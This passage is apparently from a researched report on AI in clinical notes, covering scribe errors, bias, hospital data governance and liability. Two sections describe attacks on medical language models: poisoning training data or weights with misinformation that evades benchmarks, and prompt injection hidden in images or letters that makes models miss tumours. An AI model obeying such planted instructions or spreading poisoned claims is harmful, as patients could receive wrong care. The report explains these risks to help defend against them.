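The strictness of the reviewer matters even more. For *One note in three* (2026), Fox, Markham and colleagues ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three commercial scribes, mostly in August 2026. Claude Opus 5 searched the 565 resulting notes for possible errors. Claude and GPT-5.5 then tried to refute each one, and a third model settled their disagreements. By this standard, 31.3% of the notes had at least one error. Fox and colleagues then repeated the review on 115 notes under other standards.

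| Reviewer | Instruction | Notes with an error |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Reject the error if there is any defence | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | Reject the error if there is any defence | 54.8% |
| Both, with a third model for ties | Reject the error if there is any defence | 27.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Keep it if a reasonable reviewer would want a correction | 96.5% |

A hospital that compares two vendors' error rates without knowing how each was measured could easily choose the worse product. The strict figure is probably too low, because two clinicians who reviewed samples judged all 13 of the rejected errors they saw to be genuine, along with 32 of 33 confirmed ones. However, the scribes had no patient records to consult, and some errors, such as invented names, might not occur in a hospital that supplied those records. Without invented identities and dates, the rate falls to 24.8%. Fox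 works at Composo, a company that evaluates AI systems, but the study does not test any Composo product.

Many of the errors were serious and easy to believe. One scribe replaced the ibuprofen a patient took for menstrual cramps with nifedipine, a blood pressure drug. In a consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer about allergies was inaudible, but the note recorded an allergy to aspirin. That error could lead doctors to withhold an important treatment for a heart attack. Two of the scribes described physical examinations in notes of telephone calls.

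Error rates from real visits come from older software. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026) asked 31 physicians at the University of California, Davis, to check drafts of their own notes in July and August 2024. Of 356 drafts, 18% left out something the physician would have included, 11.5% contained something invented and 5.3% had an error that could cause serious harm if left uncorrected. The physicians usually checked a draft a few hours after the visit and had no transcript, so they may have missed errors in details they had forgotten.

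These rates don't show whether AI notes are worse than the notes they replace. In *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, reviewers compared 18 pairs of notes from the same outpatient appointments. The AI notes scored higher for thoroughness (4.56 against 3.94 out of 5) and slightly lower for accuracy (4.67 against 4.83). Fox and colleagues also cite a vendor's study that found invented information in 31% of its AI notes and 20% of physicians' notes. A fair trial would have the same reviewers check both kinds of note without knowing which was which.

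Fine-tuning doesn't necessarily prevent hallucinations. In *Comparing performance of seven fine-tuned open-source large language models*, four models that summarised reports of blood clot removal after a stroke had hallucination rates of 23% to 25%. Nearly half of these errors gave the wrong side of the body, and the side was also one of the details the reports mentioned most often.

An error can also spread once it is in the record. *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (2026) describes an experiment in which language models summarised MIMIC-III records to which AI-written text had been added. Tentative diagnoses with no support in the original record passed into the summaries, and standard quality scores did not detect them. The experiment covered only one round of copying, so such errors could spread further in a real hospital.

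### The same illness in different words

As with de-identification tools, average scores can hide worse performance for some patients. In *Same Illness, Different Voice*, Singh, Deka and Chennareddy (2026) had a Gemini model retell the patient cases from 1,000 exam questions in three ways. The first version used a clinician's language. In the second, the patient described the illness along with money and work problems. In the third, the patient described it in terms of family, tradition and bodily metaphor. Software checked that every original fact was still there, and three physicians who reviewed 100 of the cases found nothing missing.

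Twelve open models, with 3 to 24 billion parameters, answered 63.5% of the questions correctly in the clinical version, 54.6% in the version about money and work, and 53.1% in the cultural version. All 12 did worse on both versions written in a patient's voice than on the clinical one. Accuracy fell by an average of 9.6 percentage points, which meant 26% more wrong answers. Larger models were more accurate overall, but their gap was no smaller. Medical training did not reliably help, and the medical model MedGemma had the second-largest gap.

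In one case, a patient with a form of dementia says, "I do not see phantoms or spirits that are not there," where the clinical version has "no hallucinations". Eight of 11 models chose the right diagnosis from the clinical version. From the patient's version, eight chose Lewy body dementia, a disease known for visual hallucinations, as if the patient had reported seeing spirits.

The patient's voice may not have caused the whole gap. Gemini generated the clinical versions at a temperature of 0.25 and the patient versions at 0.90. Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses words, so the patient versions may have differed in ways unrelated to voice. They were also more than twice as long, though Singh and colleagues found that length did not explain the gap. A gap of 6.8 points remained in 84 cases where the patient's account happened to include the whole original question. But the researchers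 did not test neutral retellings at the higher temperature, and they describe the result as sensitivity to these particular retellings. The voices are also synthetic, so the size of the gap for real patients is unknown.

Telling the models to ignore how the patient spoke removed only 14% of the gap. When each model first rewrote the account as a clinical case and then answered from the rewrite, the gap halved and accuracy on the patients' versions rose by 3.9 points. But the rewriting introduced new errors. About a third of the rewrites gave an age in years that the patient had not stated, and between a fifth and a third contained an invented vital sign, test result or dose. A clinic that used this method would need to keep the patient's own words next to the rewrite.

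Stating a patient's identity can change a model's advice too. *Sociodemographic biases in medical decision making by large language models* (Omar et al., 2025) tested nine models on 1,000 emergency department cases. Each case was presented once without social details and 31 times with different descriptions of the patient, while the medical facts stayed the same. The models more often recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessment when the patient was described as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. For some LGBTQIA+ groups, they recommended mental health assessments six to seven times as often as physicians considered appropriate. They recommended CT and MRI scans more often for patients described as having high incomes.

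Newer and more specialised models have not clearly fixed this bias. Singh and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Poulain and colleagues, *Bias patterns in the application of LLMs for clinical decision support*, in which larger or medically tuned models were not reliably less biased. Changing one label in a written case isolates that label's effect well, but it doesn't show how often the bias changes the care of real patients, whose doctors may ignore the model's advice.

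When a patient needs an interpreter, an AI scribe can copy the interpreter's errors into the note. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* tested two scribes on simulated consultations with 20 deliberate errors, 10 in interpreting patients and 10 in interpreting clinicians. One scribe copied 8 of the patient errors and 3 of the clinician errors into its notes, and the other copied 10 and 2. They may have copied fewer clinician errors because the recording also included the clinician's original words, in the language of the note. A human scribe who spoke only that language would probably make similar mistakes. Even so, a doctor who reads such a note has little chance of catching the error, because it matches what the interpreter said.

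### False text in the training data

The errors described so far are accidental, but someone could also cause them deliberately. Data poisoning means changing a model's training text so that the model later behaves badly. *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Clinical LLMs Through Data Poisoning Attacks* points out that language models learn largely from public web pages and that researchers often build on one another's trained models. An attacker could therefore poison a clinical model without access to a hospital.

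Alber and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, replaced part of a commonly used training dataset with medical misinformation and trained models on the result. Replacing 0.001% of the tokens, or one million in 100 billion, was enough to make a model produce more harmful medical statements. The poisoned models scored as well as clean ones on standard medical benchmarks, so a hospital that chose a model by its benchmark scores would not detect the poisoning.

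As a defence, the team compared medical claims in a model's output with a knowledge graph, a database of established relations such as which drugs treat which diseases. This caught 91.9% of the harmful passages, with an F1 of 85.7%. These figures imply a precision of about 80%, so about one warning in five was false. The method could be useful for general medical advice but offers less protection for clinical notes, because a claim such as "The patient takes methadone for chronic pain" is consistent with medical knowledge even if this patient has never taken methadone.

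Attackers can also tamper with a finished model. Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2024), in *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks*, inserted false medical facts by changing about 1.1% of a model's weights, while its performance on other medical tasks held up. *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* reports a similar result for poisoned fine-tuning examples, which hardly affected benchmark scores but noticeably shifted the weights. Those shifts might help defenders detect tampering. Hospitals can reduce the risk by downloading models only from their original developers and checking that the files are unchanged, but this does not help if the developer's own training text was poisoned.

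### Instructions hidden in documents

A generative model receives the user's request and a document as one sequence of tokens, and it may follow an instruction in the document as if the user had written it. Exploiting this is called prompt injection. A referral letter, a patient's message or a scanned image could contain such an instruction in text that a person would hardly notice. Unlike data poisoning, the attack requires no access to the model or its training data.

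*Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology* (Clusmann et al., 2025) tested 594 attacks on four models that can read images, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Instructions embedded in medical images could make all four give harmful answers, such as failing to report a visible tumour. Developers have since replaced these models, so the results are a poor guide to how often the attacks would work now.

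Developers can limit the damage from an attack even if the model doesn't recognise it. They can have the system accept only labels from a fixed list, which blocks false paragraphs, and they can leave it unable to send messages or change prescriptions. Neither restriction prevents a wrong label or a misleading summary. To catch those errors, hospitals depend on a person comparing the output with the source, and that person may not be able to see a hidden instruction.

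### What clinicians catch

Clinicians are supposed to correct errors before they sign a note. In the Davis pilot, physicians changed a median of 9% of the words in a draft and left 14.9% of the drafts untouched. These figures alone don't show carelessness, because the physicians found no problems in about two thirds of the drafts they formally checked. Giving clinicians drafts with known errors is a better test of how carefully they review.

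In a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues, primary care physicians reviewed AI-written replies to patients' messages and missed two thirds of the erroneous drafts on average, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. Epocrates, a medical reference service, reports that physicians submitted 35% to 45% of the erroneous drafts unedited and that 75% of the physicians considered the drafts safe.

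Training in AI may not be enough to prevent over-reliance. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a randomised trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. They worked through six invented cases and were free to consult ChatGPT. One group received correct suggestions, while the other received some with serious errors that the researchers had inserted. The second group scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning. The trial's preprint, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, describes no comparison group without ChatGPT, so the result shows the harm of bad advice rather than the overall effect of using AI.

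Experience only partly protects readers from wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from AI. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the readers a reason to trust the rest, and a good AI scribe would build the same trust over weeks of use.

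Some evidence on human review is more encouraging. In *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, general cardiologists reported clinically significant hallucinations in 6.5% of responses from AMIE, Google's medical model. The trial found that cardiologists working with AMIE identified most hallucinations and made fewer errors overall. But the 6.5% is based on the cardiologists' own reports, so it leaves out any hallucinations they missed. The review *For the record*, which covers speech technology in clinical records, cites evidence that significant errors in notes made with speech recognition fell from 63.6% to 7.8% after human review.

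Speech recognition errors may be easier to catch than invented or omitted facts because they often look odd. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* reports that a Dutch cardiology clinic found its scribe had turned pantoprazole, a stomach drug, into "plantenzorg", meaning plant care. Even a tired doctor would probably notice that, but could more easily miss an invented aspirin allergy, which looks like any other allergy, or a real one that the scribe left out.

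Automated checkers have the same weakness. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a companion to Fox and colleagues' audit, tested whether language models could distinguish faulty notes from clean ones. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, the models scored 0.79 to 0.94 when the notes contained added or altered facts, but only 0.50 to 0.63 when a fact was missing. The most sensitive method the team developed lists the facts in the transcript and looks for each in the note. It caught 36.9% of the notes with an omission and wrongly flagged 6.2% of the clean ones.

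Fox and colleagues advise clinicians to focus on the parts of a note where they found the most serious errors: allergies and medications, examination findings, the patient's identity, the diagnosis, and plans recorded as already done. This would take less time than rereading everything, but they did not test how many errors it would catch. A hospital could find out by adding known errors, including omissions, to practice drafts and counting how many its clinicians correct.

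## Where patient data goes, 2023–2026

The rules that protect a patient's note depend largely on whose computer runs the model. Suppose the note from earlier sections, "Stopped lisinopril because of cough; started losartan 50 mg daily", has the patient's name at the top. A doctor can enter it into a model on the hospital's own server or into a service that an outside company runs under contract with the hospital. The patient can also download the note and paste it into a consumer chatbot. The table shows what usually happens to the text in each case. The chatbot information is based on the terms of OpenAI's health features.

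| | Hospital's own server | Vendor's cloud under contract | Consumer chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the text | The hospital | The hospital and the vendor | The chatbot company, as well as the hospital |
| How long | The hospital decides | Depends on the contract and settings | Until the user deletes the chat, then up to 30 days |
| Use for training | The hospital decides, within the law | Usually ruled out by the vendor's terms | Ruled out for the company's foundation models |
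| US law | HIPAA | HIPAA, for both parties | Usually consumer law instead of HIPAA |
| EU law | GDPR | GDPR, for both parties | GDPR |

### A model on the hospital's own server

One of the largest published deployments of this kind is at Cliniques universitaires Saint-Luc, a university hospital in Brussels. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel, 2025) describes how the hospital built an assistant into its record system, Epic. The assistant runs Qwen3-235B, an open Chinese model with 235 billion parameters, on a $400,000 server with eight GPUs.

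When a doctor opens the assistant, Epic issues an access token limited to the selected patient and to data the doctor is already allowed to see. The software then collects the patient's allergies, medications and chronic conditions, along with up to 20 documents, and puts them into the prompt with the doctor's question. The answer comes with a list of the documents used. Li and colleagues mentioned this approach, called retrieval, as an alternative to training on sensitive information.

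Patient data stay inside the hospital's network. The assistant can also search the hospital's procedures and guidelines, which are stored in a Microsoft cloud and contain no patient data. A hospital that copied the design would still need to check that doctors' search queries don't send patients' details to that cloud.

It is less clear how long the hospital keeps the conversations. Griot and colleagues say that nothing persists beyond the session, but the interface lists earlier conversations and the team later sorted conversations by the user's first message, so the hospital must have kept at least part of the text.

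In the study's one-month pilot, 28 senior physicians held 482 conversations with the assistant. Eighteen used it daily and five gave up after trying it. The hospital then opened it to all physicians, nurses and students, and 1,028 people held 14,910 conversations from May 8 to October 13, 2025. More than half of these users, 561, used it at least once a week.

These figures suggest regular but light use. The paper gives a median of one conversation per user per day. This must count only days when a person used the assistant, because 14,910 conversations among 1,028 people is about 14.5 each over up to five months. The server handles about two requests a second, so in principle it could have processed all 20,225 messages in about three hours. The hospital also uses the server for other work, such as medical coding. Griot and colleagues estimate that a hospital running only a smaller model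 could buy or rent the hardware for less than $50,000.

The study did not measure whether patients did better or doctors saved time, because that would require a controlled trial. It also did not measure how often the answers were wrong. Users could rate answers, but after the pilot they rated fewer than 1%, giving 90 positive and 100 negative ratings.

Even the ratings users gave are hard to interpret. In the pilot, one physician gave a thumbs up to an answer while commenting that it had misreported an eye operation. The only answer reported as a hallucination said that doctors were considering palliative care, which was true, although nobody had written it in the record.

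### What a small local model can do

Few hospitals can spend $400,000 on a server. In *“Small” Large Language Models in the Hospital*, Xu, Pythoud and colleagues (2026) tested six open models with 8 to 24 billion parameters on three older GPUs at Lausanne University Hospital. They ran the models on the hospital's stored French records, without worked examples or fine-tuning, and no doctor used the answers.

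| Task | Material | Best result from a small model |
|---|---|---|
| Finding two planted sentences | 500 letters | F1 of 0.998 |
| Marking identifiers | 3,687 records | Macro F1 of 0.34 |
| Finding side effects of cancer immunotherapy | 400 letters | Macro F1 of 0.35 |
| Translating letters into English | 20 letters | Clinicians satisfied with three models |
| Rewriting letters for patients | 14 letters | No model consistently satisfactory |
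| Suggesting diagnoses and treatments | 10 cases | No model satisfactory |

The planted sentences said that a dinosaur was called Jackson and that Jackson was purple, and the models had to give the dinosaur's colour. This tests whether a model can find a fact in a long letter, but it requires no medical judgement, and no sentence in a real letter looks much like the answer.

Xu and colleagues conclude that small models are suitable for simple retrieval but not yet for more complex work. That is reasonable for the models and prompts they tested, but it doesn't show that local models in general are inadequate. A French encoder that the hospital fine-tuned on its own records also runs locally, and it scored 0.94 at marking identifiers.

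Some of the low scores may be due to how the answers were formatted. Three of the models scored 0.77 to 0.90 on dates but exactly zero on names, while another scored 0.84 on names. A model that can find dates would normally find at least a few names, so the scoring software may not have recognised the three models' answers for names.

The hardware also limited the choice of models. The GPUs could not use the 16-bit format in which developers had released some of the models, so the software stored each weight in 32 bits. A 24-billion-parameter model then takes up 96 gigabytes, more than the 72 available on the GPUs, so part of it had to run from ordinary memory. The team excluded larger models, even in compressed form. Compressed 27-billion-parameter models did well on the Finnish records described earlier, although the questions there were simpler than suggesting a diagnosis.

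### A vendor's cloud under contract

Under HIPAA, a company that handles patients' information on a hospital's behalf is a business associate. HHS allows hospitals to use cloud services if they sign a business associate agreement with the cloud provider and assess the risks. A cloud provider that stores only encrypted records and has no key is still a business associate, according to the law firm ZwillGen (2016). Password Protected's *Cloud Hosts Are Business Associates Under HIPAA Security Rule* (2016) reports that one healthcare provider paid $2.7 million to settle a case over storing patient data on a cloud server without a business associate agreement.

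HHS lists ten terms that the agreement must contain. Among other things, the vendor must:

- use the information only as the contract or the law allows;
- protect it and report any breach to the hospital;
- hold its subcontractors to the same restrictions;
- return or destroy the information when the contract ends, if feasible.

The vendor is also directly liable to the government if it breaks the rules, so the hospital doesn't have to rely on the contract alone.

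None of these terms requires the vendor to delete a note as soon as the model has answered. The *Healthcare Addendum* (OpenAI, 2024) allowed hospitals to send patient data through the programming interface (API) only with a "zero retention" setting. The company has since loosened this condition, and its list of approved API functions (OpenAI, 2026) allows customers with certain settings to use them for patient data "even if data is retained". For its hospital product, ChatGPT for Healthcare, OpenAI promises not to train on customers' data and lets them control how long it is kept.

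A vendor might also want to de-identify the notes, which takes them outside HIPAA, and use them for its own purposes. HHS advises the parties to state whether the vendor may do this. The 2024 addendum doesn't mention de-identification, so a hospital would have to check its main service contract.

An agreement with a vendor may not cover everything the vendor sells. OpenAI's *HIPAA eligible products and functionality* lists several business products and no consumer plans. It also excludes some features of the eligible products, including scheduled tasks that react to activity in other apps and an improved memory that draws on a user's past chats. These features are off by default, but a hospital's administrators can turn them on. A doctor who then used one with a patient's note would be sending the note outside the agreement.

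Staff therefore need to know their institution's rules as well as the name of the product. Columbia University's *Attestation Language* allows patient data in approved tools, including the university's own GPT service, but users of the ChatGPT service at Mount Sinai's medical school agree not to enter patient data.

In the EU, the GDPR treats health information as a special category that needs extra legal justification. The hospital is normally the "controller", which decides why and how to use the data, and the vendor is a "processor", which may act only on the hospital's documented instructions. A vendor that used the notes to train models for its own purposes would become a controller too and need its own legal basis. For risky uses, the hospital must first complete a data protection impact assessment, as Saint-Luc did. After a breach, it generally has 72 hours to tell the regulator. Further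 conditions apply if the data leave the EU.

### A breach at a vendor

Contracts and penalties don't prevent every breach. In February 2024, criminals broke into Change Healthcare, a UnitedHealth subsidiary that processes insurance claims for a large part of the US health system. UnitedHealth's chief executive told Congress they used stolen login details on a remote-access portal that did not require multi-factor authentication. The company eventually reported to HHS that the breach affected about 192.7 million people. Many of them had probably never heard of Change Healthcare, because their doctors or insurers had chosen it.

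The Change Healthcare breach shows how much damage one breach can do when thousands of healthcare providers send records to the same company. It is little evidence of how secure AI vendors are, because Change Healthcare was not providing a language model. An AI vendor that retained prompts from many hospitals could create a similar concentration of data, while one that deleted them immediately would leave much less to steal. Keeping notes on a hospital's own server avoids this concentration but leaves security to the hospital, which may have fewer specialists than a large cloud company.

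OpenAI's addendum also caps the company's total liability at $1 million or three times the customer's fees for the past year, whichever is greater. A hospital that paid $200,000 a year could recover at most $1 million, or $2 per patient if a breach exposed 500,000 patients. A large customer may be able to negotiate better terms.

### Why MIMIC's rules are stricter

PhysioNet, which distributes the MIMIC notes, requires researchers to follow a contract that is stricter than HIPAA in one respect, even though the notes are de-identified. Its *Responsible use of MIMIC data with online services like GPT* (2023) suggests several acceptable services, including Amazon Bedrock, Anthropic's Claude and Microsoft's Azure OpenAI with human review switched off.

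Since September 2025, PhysioNet has endorsed no service. It warns that even a service advertised as "zero data retention" may not qualify, because internal logs or caches can hold the text temporarily. Researchers must check the settings themselves and avoid any service whose practices they can't verify.

A hospital can send a note with the patient's name to a service that keeps it, if it has a suitable agreement with the vendor, but a researcher may not send a de-identified MIMIC note to the same service. One reason is that the vendor has a contract with the hospital but not with PhysioNet, which distributes MIMIC. Under the PhysioNet licence, users must also report any identifying details they find.

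The restrictions also cover models trained on the notes. According to PhysioNet's *Guidelines for creating datasets and models from MIMIC* (2024), researchers should treat such models as sensitive and share them only through PhysioNet, under the same agreement as the notes. This precaution is sensible because models can reproduce their training text, but it rules out posting the weights publicly.

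### What patients type into a chatbot

Whether HIPAA applies to health information depends on who holds it. The law covers healthcare providers, insurers, claims processors and their business associates, which HHS defines as those who work for one of these organisations. A patient who pastes a hospital note into ChatGPT is using the service on their own behalf, so OpenAI is not a business associate and HIPAA usually doesn't apply. The hospital must still protect its own copy.

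Other US laws give some protection. The Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that breaks its privacy promises, and one of its rules requires many health apps outside HIPAA to tell users about a breach. A few states go further. Washington, for example, requires companies to get consent before collecting health data beyond what they need to provide the service a person requested. In the EU, the GDPR applies to chatbot companies as well as hospitals.

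In *Health data privacy with AI starts before you press send*, Neely (2026) advises people to work out where their information will go, and whether HIPAA applies there, before sharing it. This has become harder because the same company may now serve both patients and hospitals under similar names.

OpenAI announced its consumer product, ChatGPT Health, in January 2026 (*Introducing ChatGPT Health*) and opened it to US adults on July 23. Users can connect their medical records and Apple Health data. According to OpenAI's *Health in ChatGPT*, the company doesn't use this information, or conversations that draw on it, to train its foundation models or target ads. Deleted chats leave its systems within 30 days, and OpenAI keeps health conversations separate, with additional encryption. At the January launch, ChatGPT Health was not available in the EU, Switzerland or the UK, according to Health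 Tech World's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Health*.

Anthropic also began letting paying US subscribers connect health records to Claude in January 2026, and said it would not train on them.

In September, OpenAI released tools that let healthcare organisations connect ChatGPT to authorised patient records (Broderick, 2026, *OpenAI announces new tools that connect ChatGPT with authorized patient records*). If a doctor using the hospital version and a patient using the consumer version asked about the same lisinopril note, HIPAA would normally cover only the doctor's question.

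The consumer terms offer some protection, but a company can change its terms, and a court can override them. In 2025, a US court hearing The New York Times's copyright case ordered OpenAI to keep consumer chats that users had deleted. The order applied to new chats for about four months. It did not cover ChatGPT Enterprise or customers with zero retention.

Patients also face a trade-off between privacy and useful answers. In Benton (2026), *A Houston Methodist physician wants patients using ChatGPT Health*, Jordan Dale, the hospital's chief medical information officer, explains that answers are less useful when patients leave out context. Someone who asks about a cough without mentioning lisinopril may get poor advice. Leaving out a name, address or record number usually doesn't make the answer worse, so patients can still protect some of their privacy.

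### Training without asking each patient

A hospital that lets a model read a patient's note to help treat that patient is using the note much as the patient would expect. Training a model on the note is more controversial because the benefit goes mostly to other people and the note may leave a lasting trace in the weights.

US law often permits the use of patients' notes without individual consent. Hospitals don't need permission to use notes for treatment, billing or many of their own operations, or to use properly de-identified notes. Researchers who want identifiable notes need either the patients' authorisation or a waiver from a review board. For MIMIC, the ethics boards waived individual consent because the project did not affect anyone's care and the notes would be de-identified.

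The practical case for waiving consent is that large collections contain the records of hundreds of thousands of people, many of whom have moved or died. Patients who can be reached and agree may also differ from the rest. If patients from a group that distrusts hospitals refuse more often, the training data will include fewer of their notes, and the model may work less well for them. Another argument for a waiver is fairness, since patients benefit from what doctors learned from earlier patients and so have some reason to let their own records help others.

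One argument for asking for patients' consent is that they tell doctors about abortions, addictions and suicidal thoughts to get treatment, and some may say less if they expect a company to train on the notes. That would harm their care and make the notes less accurate. De-identification reduces this concern but doesn't remove it, since researchers have matched some de-identified notes to patients. A patient may also object to a company profiting from the record even if nobody identifies them. Withdrawing consent later is difficult because deleting a note from an archive doesn't remove what a model has learned from it.

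Some institutions compromise by using only the records of patients who have given general consent to research. Xu and colleagues did this even though the hospital's lawyers had decided that the study did not need ethics committee approval. General consent takes far less work than asking about each project, but patients give it without knowing which models researchers will build. The EU's Health Data Space regulation, adopted in 2025, instead allows approved users to train algorithms on health data in secure settings unless a patient opts out. Most of these provisions are due to apply from 2029.

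Much of the disagreement is about who receives the notes and the model. The case for training without individual consent is strongest when both stay inside the hospital and the model helps that hospital's patients. It is much weaker when a company gets a copy of the notes or anyone can download the weights, because patients then bear a risk that the hospital can no longer control. In either case, telling patients about the training and letting them refuse would answer part of the objection, though it would introduce some bias into the data.

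Under OpenAI's 2024 addendum, a hospital that is a customer must guarantee that it has obtained any consent the law requires for OpenAI to process patient data.

### Who answers for an error

If a model summarises the lisinopril note but leaves out the cough, and another doctor prescribes the drug again, hospitals and vendors mostly hold clinicians responsible. Columbia University tells its staff that treatment decisions are the "sole responsibility of the provider and the care team". OpenAI disclaims liability for diagnosis and treatment. It also requires customers to test the service on their own tasks and let only qualified people use the output.

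These statements don't settle who would lose a lawsuit. A university policy can't bind a court, and a contract between a hospital and a vendor can't remove the rights of a patient who never signed it. In the United States, a malpractice case generally depends on whether the clinician acted with reasonable care. A court might also consider whether the hospital tested the software, or whether it gave doctors enough time to check AI drafts, since they often miss errors in them.

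US rules on medical devices apply to some of this software. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, software that supports clinical decisions is not a device if it meets several conditions:

- It doesn't analyse medical images or signals.
- It gives its recommendations to health professionals, not patients.
- It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software.

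The law also exempts administrative software, such as billing tools. In January 2026, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) revised its guidance on these conditions. It now intends not to enforce device rules against some software that gives a single recommendation, if only one option is medically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

Language models have difficulty meeting the third condition. A list of sources lets a doctor check whether the cough is in the record, but it doesn't explain why the model suggested one diagnosis over another. OpenAI states that its services are not intended for use as a medical device. A hospital that built a diagnostic tool on them would be going beyond the stated purpose and might itself have to answer to the FDA.

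Saint-Luc notified the Belgian regulator that its assistant was an in-house medical device. EU law lets hospitals make such devices for their own use if they meet safety and quality requirements. Griot and colleagues put the assistant in class IIa, a medium-risk category. In the United States, a similar tool might not be regulated as a medical device if doctors could properly review its reasoning.

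The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems. Developers must manage risks, check the quality of training data and document how the system works, while hospitals that use one must follow its instructions, assign trained people to oversee it and keep its logs. These duties don't apply yet because an amendment in force since July 2026 postponed them to December 2, 2027, and August 2, 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The earlier date is for uses listed in the Act, such as emergency triage, and the later one is for AI in products that other EU laws already regulate, such as medical devices. Saint-Luc prepared early by keeping version records, training staff and documenting the assistant's known limits.

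The GDPR and the medical device rules already apply, so patients have some protection during the delay. A new EU directive on product liability also covers software placed on the market after December 9, 2026. It lets an injured person claim compensation from the manufacturer of a defective product without proving negligence. The patient must still show that the software was defective and caused the injury, which could be hard if a doctor read and signed the faulty summary.
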